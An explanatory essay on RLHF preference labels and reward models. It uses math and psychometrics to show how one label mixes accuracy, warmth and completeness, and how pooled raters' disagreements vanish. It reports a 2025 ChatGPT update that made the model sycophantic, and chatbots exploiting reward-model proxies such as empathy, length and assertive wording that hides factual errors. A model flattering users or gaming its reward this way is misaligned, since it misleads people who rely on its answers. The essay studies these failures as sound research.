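# Separating the qualities mixed together in a single preference judgment

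## Preference labels, reward models and the qualities behind a choice

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. Chatbot developers collect very large numbers of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses so that the ones people chose tend to score higher. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of its appeal is that nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. But people prefer answers for different reasons, such as accuracy, completeness, empathy or simply length, and the label does not record them.

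In an invented example, a patient asks a chatbot what to do about a missed dose of medicine. Response A is warm and thorough. It reassures the patient, explains why doses need spacing and warns against taking two at once, but it gives the wrong interval before the next dose. Response B is curt and leaves out the warning, but it gives the right interval. A rater comparing the two picks Response A.

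The label for this pair contains only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The rater may have liked the sympathetic tone, or she may have noticed the wrong interval but thought the missing warning more dangerous. She may also not have known the right interval and mistaken length for expertise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The record would be the same in each case, so a pharmacist reading it later could not tell that A had lost on the point that mattered most to the patient's safety.

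### How raters produce the labels

Much of the labelling goes through commercial vendors. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a small contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver its data in weekly batches over about six weeks. The rater typically sees two responses side by side and marks a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. Developers commonly reduce this mark to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference for A and a strong one get the same label. Other labels come from users of the product, who click a thumbs-up or choose between two drafts, or from LLM judges, which are language models prompted to do the rater's job. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind them, so outsiders can seldom check what instructions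 the raters were given.

The chosen response need only beat the alternative on the screen. Both can be bad, as both missed-dose answers are.

The best-known documented case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors, selected by a screening test, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts produced far more than 33,000 comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues fairly call this quite high given the difficulty of the task, but it also means that the label depended on who was rating in more than one comparison in four.

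The choice also depended on the instructions. The team prioritised helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but asked raters to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A conscientious rater told to favour helpfulness could defend picking response A, but should pick B if told to favour truthfulness.

### From labels to a reward model, and on to the chatbot

A reward model assigns each response a score, $r$. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a rule under which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

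$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose that partway through training the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The formula turns the difference of 0.8 into a probability of 0.69 that a rater will pick A. The rater did pick A, so the penalty for this pair is the negative logarithm of 0.69, or 0.37. If she had picked B, the penalty would have been 1.17. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over all pairs. For this pair, it pushes A's score up and B's down, with a strength proportional to 0.31, the probability the model gave to the rater picking B.

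*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would work exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4. Response A's score therefore doesn't measure how good A is in itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores to make answers written by their contractors average zero.

A reward model is usually built from a language model. In the InstructGPT work, the team took one with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and response. When they trained on four groups of raters and tested on a fifth, the model predicted the unseen raters' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose choices it had trained on. That is about as often as the raters agreed among themselves. These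 figures measure only how well the model predicts choices. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training objective contains the label but not the qualities that decided it.

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) contrasts reward models with older automatic metrics. A metric for machine translation or factual support tends to target one narrow quality with a standard definition. A reward model has to score every kind of task with a single number, which also has to reflect whether the chatbot refused what it should refuse and kept its language civil.

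Developers then use the reward model's score to train the chatbot. In the InstructGPT set-up, the language model received a random customer prompt and wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point, because a model that drifts far enough can find responses that score well only through the reward model's mistakes. If warm, long answers won most of the labelled pairs, the reward model will tend to score warmth and length highly, even in answers that give the wrong interval, and the chatbot will learn to write warm, long answers.

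How much harm this does in practice varies. Preference training improved several of InstructGPT's qualities at once. Raters preferred its answers to those of the much larger GPT-3, and on tasks such as summarizing a supplied text it made up information about half as often (21% against 41%). By contrast, the ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this signal may have contributed, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Because the changes were released together, it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

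### What it takes to measure one quality

Psychologists met the same difficulty long before anyone trained a chatbot. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, worked out how to turn comparisons of handwriting specimens or children's drawings into positions on a scale, using the proportion of judgments that favoured each specimen. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places his model in the same family as the one Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Thurstone's first requirement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* was to specify what the judges are to compare. Two years later, *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (Thurstone, 1929) added that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object. People who rank landscape pictures by "excellence" tacitly assume that excellence forms a single line, though they might object to that description.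 A rater who answers "which response is better?" makes the same assumption about the missed-dose answers.

*Three Psychophysical Laws*, another of his 1927 papers, explains that the proportions count similar judgments, since there is no outside standard of correctness. Even if 69 raters in 100 pick response A, the interval in it is still wrong.

A quality is one distinct way in which a response can be better or worse. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, call this a "trait". The missed-dose answers differ in at least accuracy (the interval), completeness (the warning) and warmth. A method is a way of measuring a quality. To measure accuracy, one could ask raters to score each answer from 1 to 5, ask them which answer is more accurate, ask an LLM judge the same question, or have a pharmacist check both answers against the leaflet. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent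 and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every measurement combines a trait with a method, and that some of the variation in scores comes from the method alone.

In their account, reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible. If a rater gives response A a 5 for accuracy on Monday and a 2 on Thursday, her accuracy marks are unreliable. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar inconsistency in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs of closely similar exchanges, each pair scored by one person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave an identical exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

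A rater can also be completely consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who takes it to mean supportive will choose the more supportive response every time. Her answers are reliable, but they provide little evidence about which response is more informative.

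Evidence for construct validity includes both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same quality. For accuracy, the human marks, the LLM judge's verdict and the pharmacist's check should all put response B ahead. Their agreement is stronger evidence when the methods differ more. Two LLM judges built on the same underlying model may agree because they make the same errors, and Campbell and Fiske would place that agreement nearer to reliability. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different qualities are measuring different things. Marks for accuracy should favour B while marks for warmth favour A. If the two sets of marks rise and fall together across hundreds of responses, the accuracy marks may actually be measuring warmth. Because a measure can fail by correlating too highly with something it was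 meant to differ from, Campbell and Fiske proposed tabulating several traits and several methods together in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

When discriminant validity fails, the most commonly suspected cause is halo, the tendency of a rater's general impression to affect their ratings of separate qualities. A rater who likes response A may give it 5 for warmth and then, without checking the interval, 5 for accuracy. Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920. In one of his examples, which Campbell and Fiske retell, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, far higher than he thought reasonable.

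However, common sense about what is reasonable is a weak test, because some qualities really do go together. A stronger chatbot may write answers that are both kinder and more accurate, so honest marks for the two will correlate. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a critical review of the research, concludes that studies had not managed to separate this true halo from the illusory kind, and recommends a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied work. A high correlation between marks for accuracy and warmth is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the rating was careless. Pairs like the missed-dose one are useful because their qualities point in opposite directions, so a rater who marks A higher on accuracy has plainly made a mistake.

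### One rater's trade-off and a divided group of raters

A single rater's label can combine judgments of warmth, completeness and accuracy, and a set of labels can also combine the priorities of different raters. One group of 100 raters might all weigh the qualities alike and find the choice difficult, so that each has a 69% chance of picking response A. In another group of 100, 69 might always put warmth first and pick A without hesitation, while 31 always put accuracy first and pick B. Either group produces about 69 labels for A, and a reward model fitted to this pair gives the same score difference of 0.8.

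Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat both situations as cases of hidden context, their term for anything that affects the rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the information lose a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, here the average chance that a response beats the alternatives, which ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Thurstone had seen a version of this danger,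 and thought it safe to pool judges only if they did not fall into camps biased towards or against some feature of the thing they were judging.

To understand how one rater trades off different qualities, a developer has to ask about each quality separately. Those questions won't separate the views of a divided group; for that, the developer has to record who gave which label. Not every disagreement reflects a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if two raters read "helpful" differently, the developer should fix the question before tailoring the chatbot to either of them.

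### The order of the work

The sensible order for separating the qualities is to diagnose, collect, validate and then train. Diagnosis means finding out which qualities drive the existing labels, for instance whether length predicts the winner better than accuracy does. If the mixing matters for the chatbot's purpose, the developer next collects a separate judgment of each quality. These judgments need validating because raters may not keep accuracy and warmth apart, even when a form has a separate box for each. Training a reward model with several scores makes sense only after that validation. A developer who trains first may get accuracy and warmth scores that both copy the rater's general impression, and response A will then score higher on both.

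## Working out what a single label can and cannot reveal

Raters with very different priorities could have produced the score difference of 0.8 between the missed-dose answers. To see why, suppose a rater's overall opinion of a response is a weighted sum of its qualities. Let $q$ list the response's accuracy, completeness and warmth, and let $w$ list how much she cares about each. Her opinion of the response is then

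$$w \cdot q = w_{\text{acc}}\,q_{\text{acc}} + w_{\text{comp}}\,q_{\text{comp}} + w_{\text{warm}}\,q_{\text{warm}}$$

If $\Delta q$ stands for A's qualities minus B's, the Bradley-Terry chance that she picks A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \Delta q}}$$

An appendix to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes the ideal reward in the same way, with weights that depend on the prompt. Accuracy, for example, should count for far more than politeness in the answer to a factual question.

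Suppose response A trails by one point on accuracy, leads by one on completeness and leads by two on warmth. Here are three raters who would each pick it 69% of the time:

| Rater | Weight on accuracy | Weight on completeness | Weight on warmth | $w \cdot \Delta q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about accuracy | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 0.8 |
| Cares most about completeness | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.2 + 1.0 + 0 = 0.8 |
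| Cares only about warmth | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |

A fourth rater might care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1.0, but not know the right interval and believe A is 0.8 points more accurate. She would also pick A 69% of the time. So we can't tell from the label alone which qualities a rater cares about or what she believes about the responses.

One label doesn't even reveal that $w \cdot \Delta q$ is 0.8. A rater is 2.2 times as likely to pick A if it is 0.8 as she is if it is −0.8, so her choice is weak evidence about which answer she thinks is better. If 100 similar raters judge the pair and 69 pick A, the estimate is the logarithm of the odds, ln(69/31), which is 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.2. More raters would make that estimate more precise, but no number of labels for this pair would let us distinguish between the rows of the table.

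The problem is worse when nobody has defined the qualities. A developer could replace accuracy and warmth with their sum and their difference, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same scores. The labels alone therefore can't show that raters think in terms of accuracy and warmth. Methods such as principal components can extract directions from the labels, but someone still has to work out what each direction means.

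A judge can also easily pick the right response for a bad reason, because there are only two to pick from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared LLM judges' explanations of their choices with human critiques. For strong models, 20–30% of the correct choices came with a flawed explanation. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics problems, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right answer. The percentages are approximate because an automated comparison decided which explanations were flawed.

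### What extra information settles it

The log-odds of picking A equal $w \cdot \Delta q$, so a developer who knows either $w$ or $\Delta q$ can work out the other.

Suppose first that the developer has measured the qualities and wants the weights. The missed-dose pair gives one equation with three unknown weights. Suppose another pair differs only in accuracy, by one point, and raters pick the more accurate answer 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1.0, so the weight on accuracy is 1.0. A third pair differs only in completeness, also by one point, and raters pick the more complete answer 65% of the time, so the weight on completeness is 0.6. Substituting both weights into the missed-dose equation gives −1.0 + 0.6 + 2$w_{\text{warm}}$ = 0.8, so the weight on warmth is 0.6. With thousands of pairs, a developer would estimate the weights by logistic regression of the labels on the quality differences.

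The pairs have to vary in different ways. A more extreme copy of the missed-dose pair, with differences of −2, 2 and 4, would have log-odds of 1.6 and repeat the first equation. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) contains a general version of this point. For scores that are weighted sums, the fitted weights approach the true ones, but only in a measure of distance that depends on how the data vary. If no pair in the data differs in some direction, that measure leaves out any error in that direction, however large.

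It also helps to know what raters were told to judge and which labels came from the same person. If a developer tells pharmacists to judge accuracy alone, and they manage it, their choices measure the accuracy difference directly. Another group could judge warmth and a third completeness. Even without such instructions, knowing that one person gave a set of forty labels is useful because one set of weights then has to explain all forty. If the developer has also measured the qualities and the pairs vary enough, she can estimate that person's weights separately.

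All of this assumes that the list of qualities is complete.

### When the reward model misses a quality

Suppose raters give each response an overall mark equal to 0.2 times its empathy (the warmth of the missed-dose answers) plus 1.0 times its accuracy. Both scores are standardised, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation across responses is 0.7. The reward model can recognise sympathetic wording but can't check medical facts, so it has to predict the mark from empathy alone. Linear regression gives it this weight:

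$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{empathy},\ \text{mark})}{\text{Var}(\text{empathy})} = 0.2 + 0.7 \times 1.0 = 0.9$$

Empathy gets its own 0.2, plus 0.7 because empathetic answers in the data also tend to be accurate. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

On responses like those in the training data, 0.9 is the best possible weight. An answer two standard deviations above average in empathy will typically be 1.4 standard deviations above average in accuracy, so its expected mark is 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.8. The model explains 61% of the variation in marks, and testing it on held-out responses from the same source would reveal no problem.

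Problems arise when a developer trains a chatbot against the reward model. Suppose training raises the chatbot's empathy by two standard deviations and leaves its accuracy unchanged. The reward model predicts a gain of 1.8, but the true gain is 0.4. If the added empathy displaces some facts and accuracy falls by half a standard deviation, the reward model still predicts a gain of 1.8, but the true change is −0.1.

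The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for the logistic regression used in Bradley-Terry training. In a logistic model, the unseen quality also makes choices look more random, which pulls all the weights towards zero. If the standardised scores are normally distributed differences between paired responses, the same figures give a weight of roughly 0.8 instead of 0.9, which is still about four times too high.

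Real reward models have more than one stand-in for a quality they don't measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that they typically rely on several correlated features at once, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that they often rely on such features more than the training data warrant. Suppose the model in the example also takes length as an input, although raters don't care about length. If length has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy and 0.4 with empathy, regression gives a weight of 0.80 to empathy and 0.26 to length. If a developer notices the weight on length and removes length from the inputs, the weight on empathy goes back up to 0.9. Empathy is then standing in for more of the missing accuracy, so the lasting remedy is to measure accuracy itself.

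### Why correlated qualities are hard to tell apart

Measuring both qualities removes this bias, but a strong correlation between them still makes the weights imprecise. Take a linear regression on two standardised qualities, with $n$ observations, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$. The variance of either estimated weight is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{w}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \times \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

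The second factor is the variance inflation factor. It is 1 when the qualities are unrelated, about 2 at a correlation of 0.7, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. At a correlation of 0.9, the developer needs 5.3 times as many observations to estimate a weight as precisely as she could with unrelated qualities. With the same number of observations, the standard error is 2.3 times as large.

A regression that overestimates the weight on empathy will also usually underestimate the weight on accuracy. When the two qualities have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference between their weights is ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, while the variance of the sum is about half. Researchers can clearly tell from the data that raters like responses that are both empathetic and accurate, but can tell little about which of the two qualities raters like. Two teams with different samples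 could therefore report opposite priorities and predict new labels equally well.

For preference labels, the correlation that matters is between the differences within pairs. A developer can lower this correlation without changing what raters think by looking for pairs like the missed-dose one, in which the warmer answer is less accurate.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* extends the idea beyond weighted sums with a quantity called connectivity. It compares how much two candidate score functions differ on the training pairs with how much they differ on the responses that matter later. If they differ a lot on the later responses but hardly at all on the training pairs, the labels can't show which one is right. For weighted sums, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. For two standardised qualities with correlation $\rho$, that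 eigenvalue is $1 - \rho$, or 0.1 when $\rho = 0.9$. The paper's bound on the error is inversely proportional to it.

The same team tried the measure on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The two safety datasets had low connectivity to the test data, and models trained on them got 74–75% of pairs right. SHP had the highest connectivity, and the model trained on it got 78% right. UltraFeedback itself had less connectivity than SHP but larger score differences, and its model got 82% right. With only four datasets and test labels that came from another reward model, the evidence is suggestive at best.

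### Raters who want different things

So far, one set of weights has described all raters. Now suppose half the raters care only about empathy and half only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1. Response A leads by two points on empathy and trails by one on accuracy. Raters who care about empathy pick A with probability 0.88, while those who care about accuracy pick it with probability 0.27.

Half the raters are 88% likely to pick A, and the other half are 73% likely to pick B. Pooled together, their labels favour A 57% of the time, which a Bradley-Terry model turns into a score difference of 0.3. The pooled labels look like a near-tie, even though almost nobody finds the choice close. The fitted difference is also smaller than the average of the raters' own score differences, which is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

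Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis can recover the two camps from the labels if the labels are anonymous and raters must choose one response. They describe each comparison by the overall preference for one response, the lasting disagreement between raters, and the share of judgments that would have been ties or refusals if the form had allowed them. Anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall preference. An even split could mean that everyone is guessing, that two camps firmly disagree, or that everyone thinks the responses are equally good.

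Asking the same rater twice separates the first two possibilities. In the mixed group, two different raters disagree 49% of the time, but one rater asked twice disagrees with herself only 30% of the time. If all raters had the same mild lean towards A, both figures would be 49%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two figures is always half the variance between raters in their average choice (coded +1 for A and −1 for B), which is their measure of lasting disagreement. To find the hidden ties, the developer has to add a "neither" option.

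The result holds only if the rater's second answer is a fresh judgment. A rater who remembers her first answer and repeats it makes the disagreement look more lasting than it is. So far the team has checked the method only on synthetic data built to fit the theory. In those tests, forced choices alone were close to useless for deciding whether to average the disagreement away, personalise the chatbot or ask raters for more. With both repeated questions and a "neither" option, the method reliably recovered the right decision.

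Repeated labels on the same pair show that raters are split, but not which quality they are split over. To find that out, the developer needs to compare each rater's choices across several pairs with measured qualities. In the example, if a new pair differed only in accuracy, the half of the raters who judge by accuracy would clearly prefer one response, while the half who judge by empathy would have to guess.

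Asking raters to choose the best of three responses can also show which responses appeal to the same people. Suppose two answers are warm and one is accurate. Half the raters want warmth, half want accuracy, and nobody prefers one warm answer to the other. Every pair then splits 50–50, so a Bradley-Terry model predicts that each answer will be the favourite of a third of the raters. But when raters see all three, the accurate answer wins half the time and the warm answers win a quarter each, because they split the votes of the raters who want warmth.

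In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) trace this puzzle to a 1960 example about red and blue buses and prove a general version for normally distributed opinions. With three or more responses, infinitely many patterns of correlation between opinions produce exactly the same pairwise choices, but best-of-three choices determine the pattern. The rankings by InstructGPT's contractors contained this kind of information. A developer loses it by splitting rankings into separate pairs without recording which pairs came from the same ranking.

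### What a reward model learns from mixed labels

Most reward models train on labels pooled from different raters. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that even if each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model, the pooled group generally doesn't. When it doesn't, no single set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all the group's choice rates.

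According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, training a Bradley-Terry model finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. "Closest" here means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. In a simulation with 131,072 labels, the predicted choice rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the model could fit the data and by 6.6 when it couldn't. More labels would not have removed most of that difference. The paper also shows that a perfect fit is possible if and only if, for each prompt, drawing winning and losing responses independently could produce the same choice rates. This condition may fail when someone made the winning responses by editing the losing ones.

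Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count (their average win rate). The theorem covers a finite set of responses to one prompt. It assumes that the developer compares pairs chosen uniformly at random, has unlimited labels, and uses a reward model that can give any response any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training settles when the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its opponents, equals the response's actual average win rate:

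$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_y - r_z)}}$$

The right-hand side rises with the score $r_y$, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. Real reward models are trained on a tiny fraction of the possible pairs and have to generalise from one prompt to another, so they only approximate this ranking. If the developer first replaces each set of labels with the majority's choice, training instead ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule.

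The Borda ranking matches the raters' average opinion when their hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. That condition is likely to fail when raters care about different qualities, because they will mostly agree about an answer that is warm and accurate but disagree about one that is warm and wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average opinion from comparisons alone. The group described earlier picked A 57% of the time and favoured A by 0.5 on average. A second group, in which 60% of raters prefer A by 3 points and 40% prefer B by 10, would also pick A 57% of the time, but it favours B by 2.2 on average. Because the two groups' labels look the same, any method that gets one group right will get the other wrong. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to every preference model in which the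 chance of a choice changes smoothly with the strength of opinion. However, they also show that linking just two labels from the same person is enough to estimate how much raters vary, and they use this estimate to partly correct training.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the Borda count with three equal groups of raters, where one strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. On average raters like the long and short summaries best, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count because it narrowly beats each of the others. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours compromise answers that no group strongly dislikes, and that critics say it rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the alternative, giving in to the people with the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous. Whether a compromise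 is better depends on the case. A medium-length summary does little harm, but a dose halfway between the accurate one and a comforting one is no use to the patient.

The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the data. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited labels. They checked 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and found that in 20% of them, some change in how often each option appeared would alter the Borda ranking. Near-copies cause the same problem, because a chatbot that produces ten versions of one answer gives that answer extra influence over the scores of all the others.

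Shirali and colleagues found that ignoring differences between groups of raters made a reward model modestly less accurate. They relabelled a public set of chatbot conversations as if three groups of raters wanted long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the groups' average opinion on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for a model trained only on labels that all three groups agreed on. These raters were simulated, however, and judged text only by its length.

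Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a real dataset with mixed labels, Anthropic's public HH-RLHF, which combines comparisons labelled for helpfulness with comparisons labelled for harmlessness. A reward model trained on all of it isn't told which instruction applied to each comparison. The team tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness labels rated the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The model trained on the harmlessness labels was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

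They also built a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. They used the spread to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves, and attributed the rest to hidden differences. The responses explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. In a second version of the model, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The mixture was lowest both times, so the measure did detect the mixing. But a developer can't conclude much from one value alone, because 0.53 came from the mixture in the first version and from the harmlessness labels, which followed a single instruction, in the second. Scoring responses by the bottom end of the spread in the second version cut the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13%, while helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66%.

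### Whether a more detailed model would help

Reward models convert each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and compute the score from that list, so two responses with the same representation must get the same score. If a model fails to account for accuracy, a natural fix is a more detailed representation, which lets it tell more responses apart. But when raters have different preferences, the added detail can also expose disagreements that no single score can resolve.

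Suppose one third of raters care only about accuracy and rank three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst. Another third care only about completeness and rank them 2, 3, 1. The rest care only about warmth and rank them 3, 1, 2. Then two thirds of raters prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Giving each response a single score can't reproduce this cycle, because all three score differences would have to be positive, yet they must add up to zero.

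Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with the same choice rates to divide a reward model's error into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from choice rates that no single score can match, even when the model distinguishes the responses. They assume that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with her own opinions, that each more detailed representation keeps all the distinctions of the simpler one, and that scores are bounded. They prove that as the representation gets more detailed, the lower bound on the embedding loss falls and the bound on the agreement cost rises.

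In experiments on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, the two parts of the error moved in opposite directions, as predicted. The total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail, and Dong and colleagues conclude that both the simplest and the most detailed representations can be poor choices.

A more detailed representation can produce any scores that a simpler one could, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting, the extra detail can't raise the lowest achievable error. In the three-response cycle, the best a reward model can do is give all three responses the same score. If its representation can't tell responses 1 and 3 apart, all of the error counts as embedding loss. If it can tell all three apart, the same amount of error counts as agreement cost, so the extra detail changes only how the error is classified. Where richer representations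 did worse in the experiments, the likely causes are limited data or imperfect fitting. Giving a reward model information about accuracy is still worth doing, but it won't settle a disagreement between raters who want accuracy and raters who want warmth.

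## Finding out which qualities drive existing labels

A developer who has preference labels but no record of the reasons can check which qualities correlate with being preferred. She measures each quality on both responses in every pair, then runs the logistic regression of labels on quality differences described earlier, with a constant added. If response A is always shown on the left, the constant measures any tendency to pick the left-hand response. Dividing each quality's differences by their standard deviation before fitting makes the weights comparable.

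Suppose the estimated weight on empathy is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.1. If two responses are otherwise level, a lead of one standard deviation in empathy raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The 95% interval for the weight runs from 0.2 to 0.6, which puts the interval for that chance at 55% to 65%. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the labels are independent. If one rater supplied 500 of them, the formula makes the result look more certain than it is, and the developer has to group the labels by rater when she calculates the error. A very wide interval often means that two qualities seldom vary separately in the data, which causes the variance inflation described earlier.

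The weights describe associations with the choice, so we can't infer from them what the rater was thinking. A positive weight on accuracy could mean that raters checked the facts, or that accurate answers were also better in some way that nobody measured. A weight near zero could mean that raters don't care about accuracy, that they couldn't judge it, or that the two responses were usually equally accurate.

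The weights also depend on how well the developer measured each quality. In the earlier example, raters gave empathy a weight of 0.2 and accuracy a weight of 1.0, and the two qualities had a correlation of 0.7. Suppose the developer measures empathy perfectly, but her accuracy scores contain random error with as much variance as accuracy itself. A linear regression will then give empathy a weight of 0.66 and accuracy a weight of 0.34, which reverses their order. Because the two qualities are correlated, the regression attributes some of accuracy's effect to empathy. Facts are usually harder to check than tone, so such errors tend to make raters look more superficial than they are.

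### Factual errors and confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran an early regression of this kind on overall marks. They collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers recorded whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, and a different group gave it an overall mark from 1 to 5. Using separate groups was sensible, because overall marks followed the errors more closely when they came from people who had just checked for errors.

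Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the overall mark. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. The other four kinds, which included harmful content, had no weight, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the regression could hardly have detected an effect. The low weight on factual errors may partly reflect unreliable measurement, since crowdworkers agreed less about them than about any other kind, scoring 0.64 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals.

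Raters might have given factual errors little weight because they didn't mind them or because they didn't see them. A second experiment points to the latter. Hosking and colleagues told the language models to write in a hesitant or an assertive style, hid that instruction from the crowdworkers, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

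| Style | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers checked about 300 answers across five styles, so each of their figures rests on no more than about 15 errors, and they call their own judgments a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate. The gap between the two groups on assertive answers is still too large to dismiss. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall marks, although better answers may sound more assertive.

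These results all concern labels, but Hosking and colleagues also report a preliminary finding about language models. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. However, the two models differ in many ways besides their use of human feedback, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause.

Later work on labels is somewhat more favorable to raters. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) planted one to three wrong numbers, names or dates in one of two similar long answers. Three human annotators called 18% of the comparisons ties and chose the answer without the planted errors in 77% of the rest. They were therefore right in roughly 63% of all comparisons and wrong in 19%. So raters catch many errors when both answers sound alike, but a reward model trained on their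 choices would still learn from a good number of mistakes.

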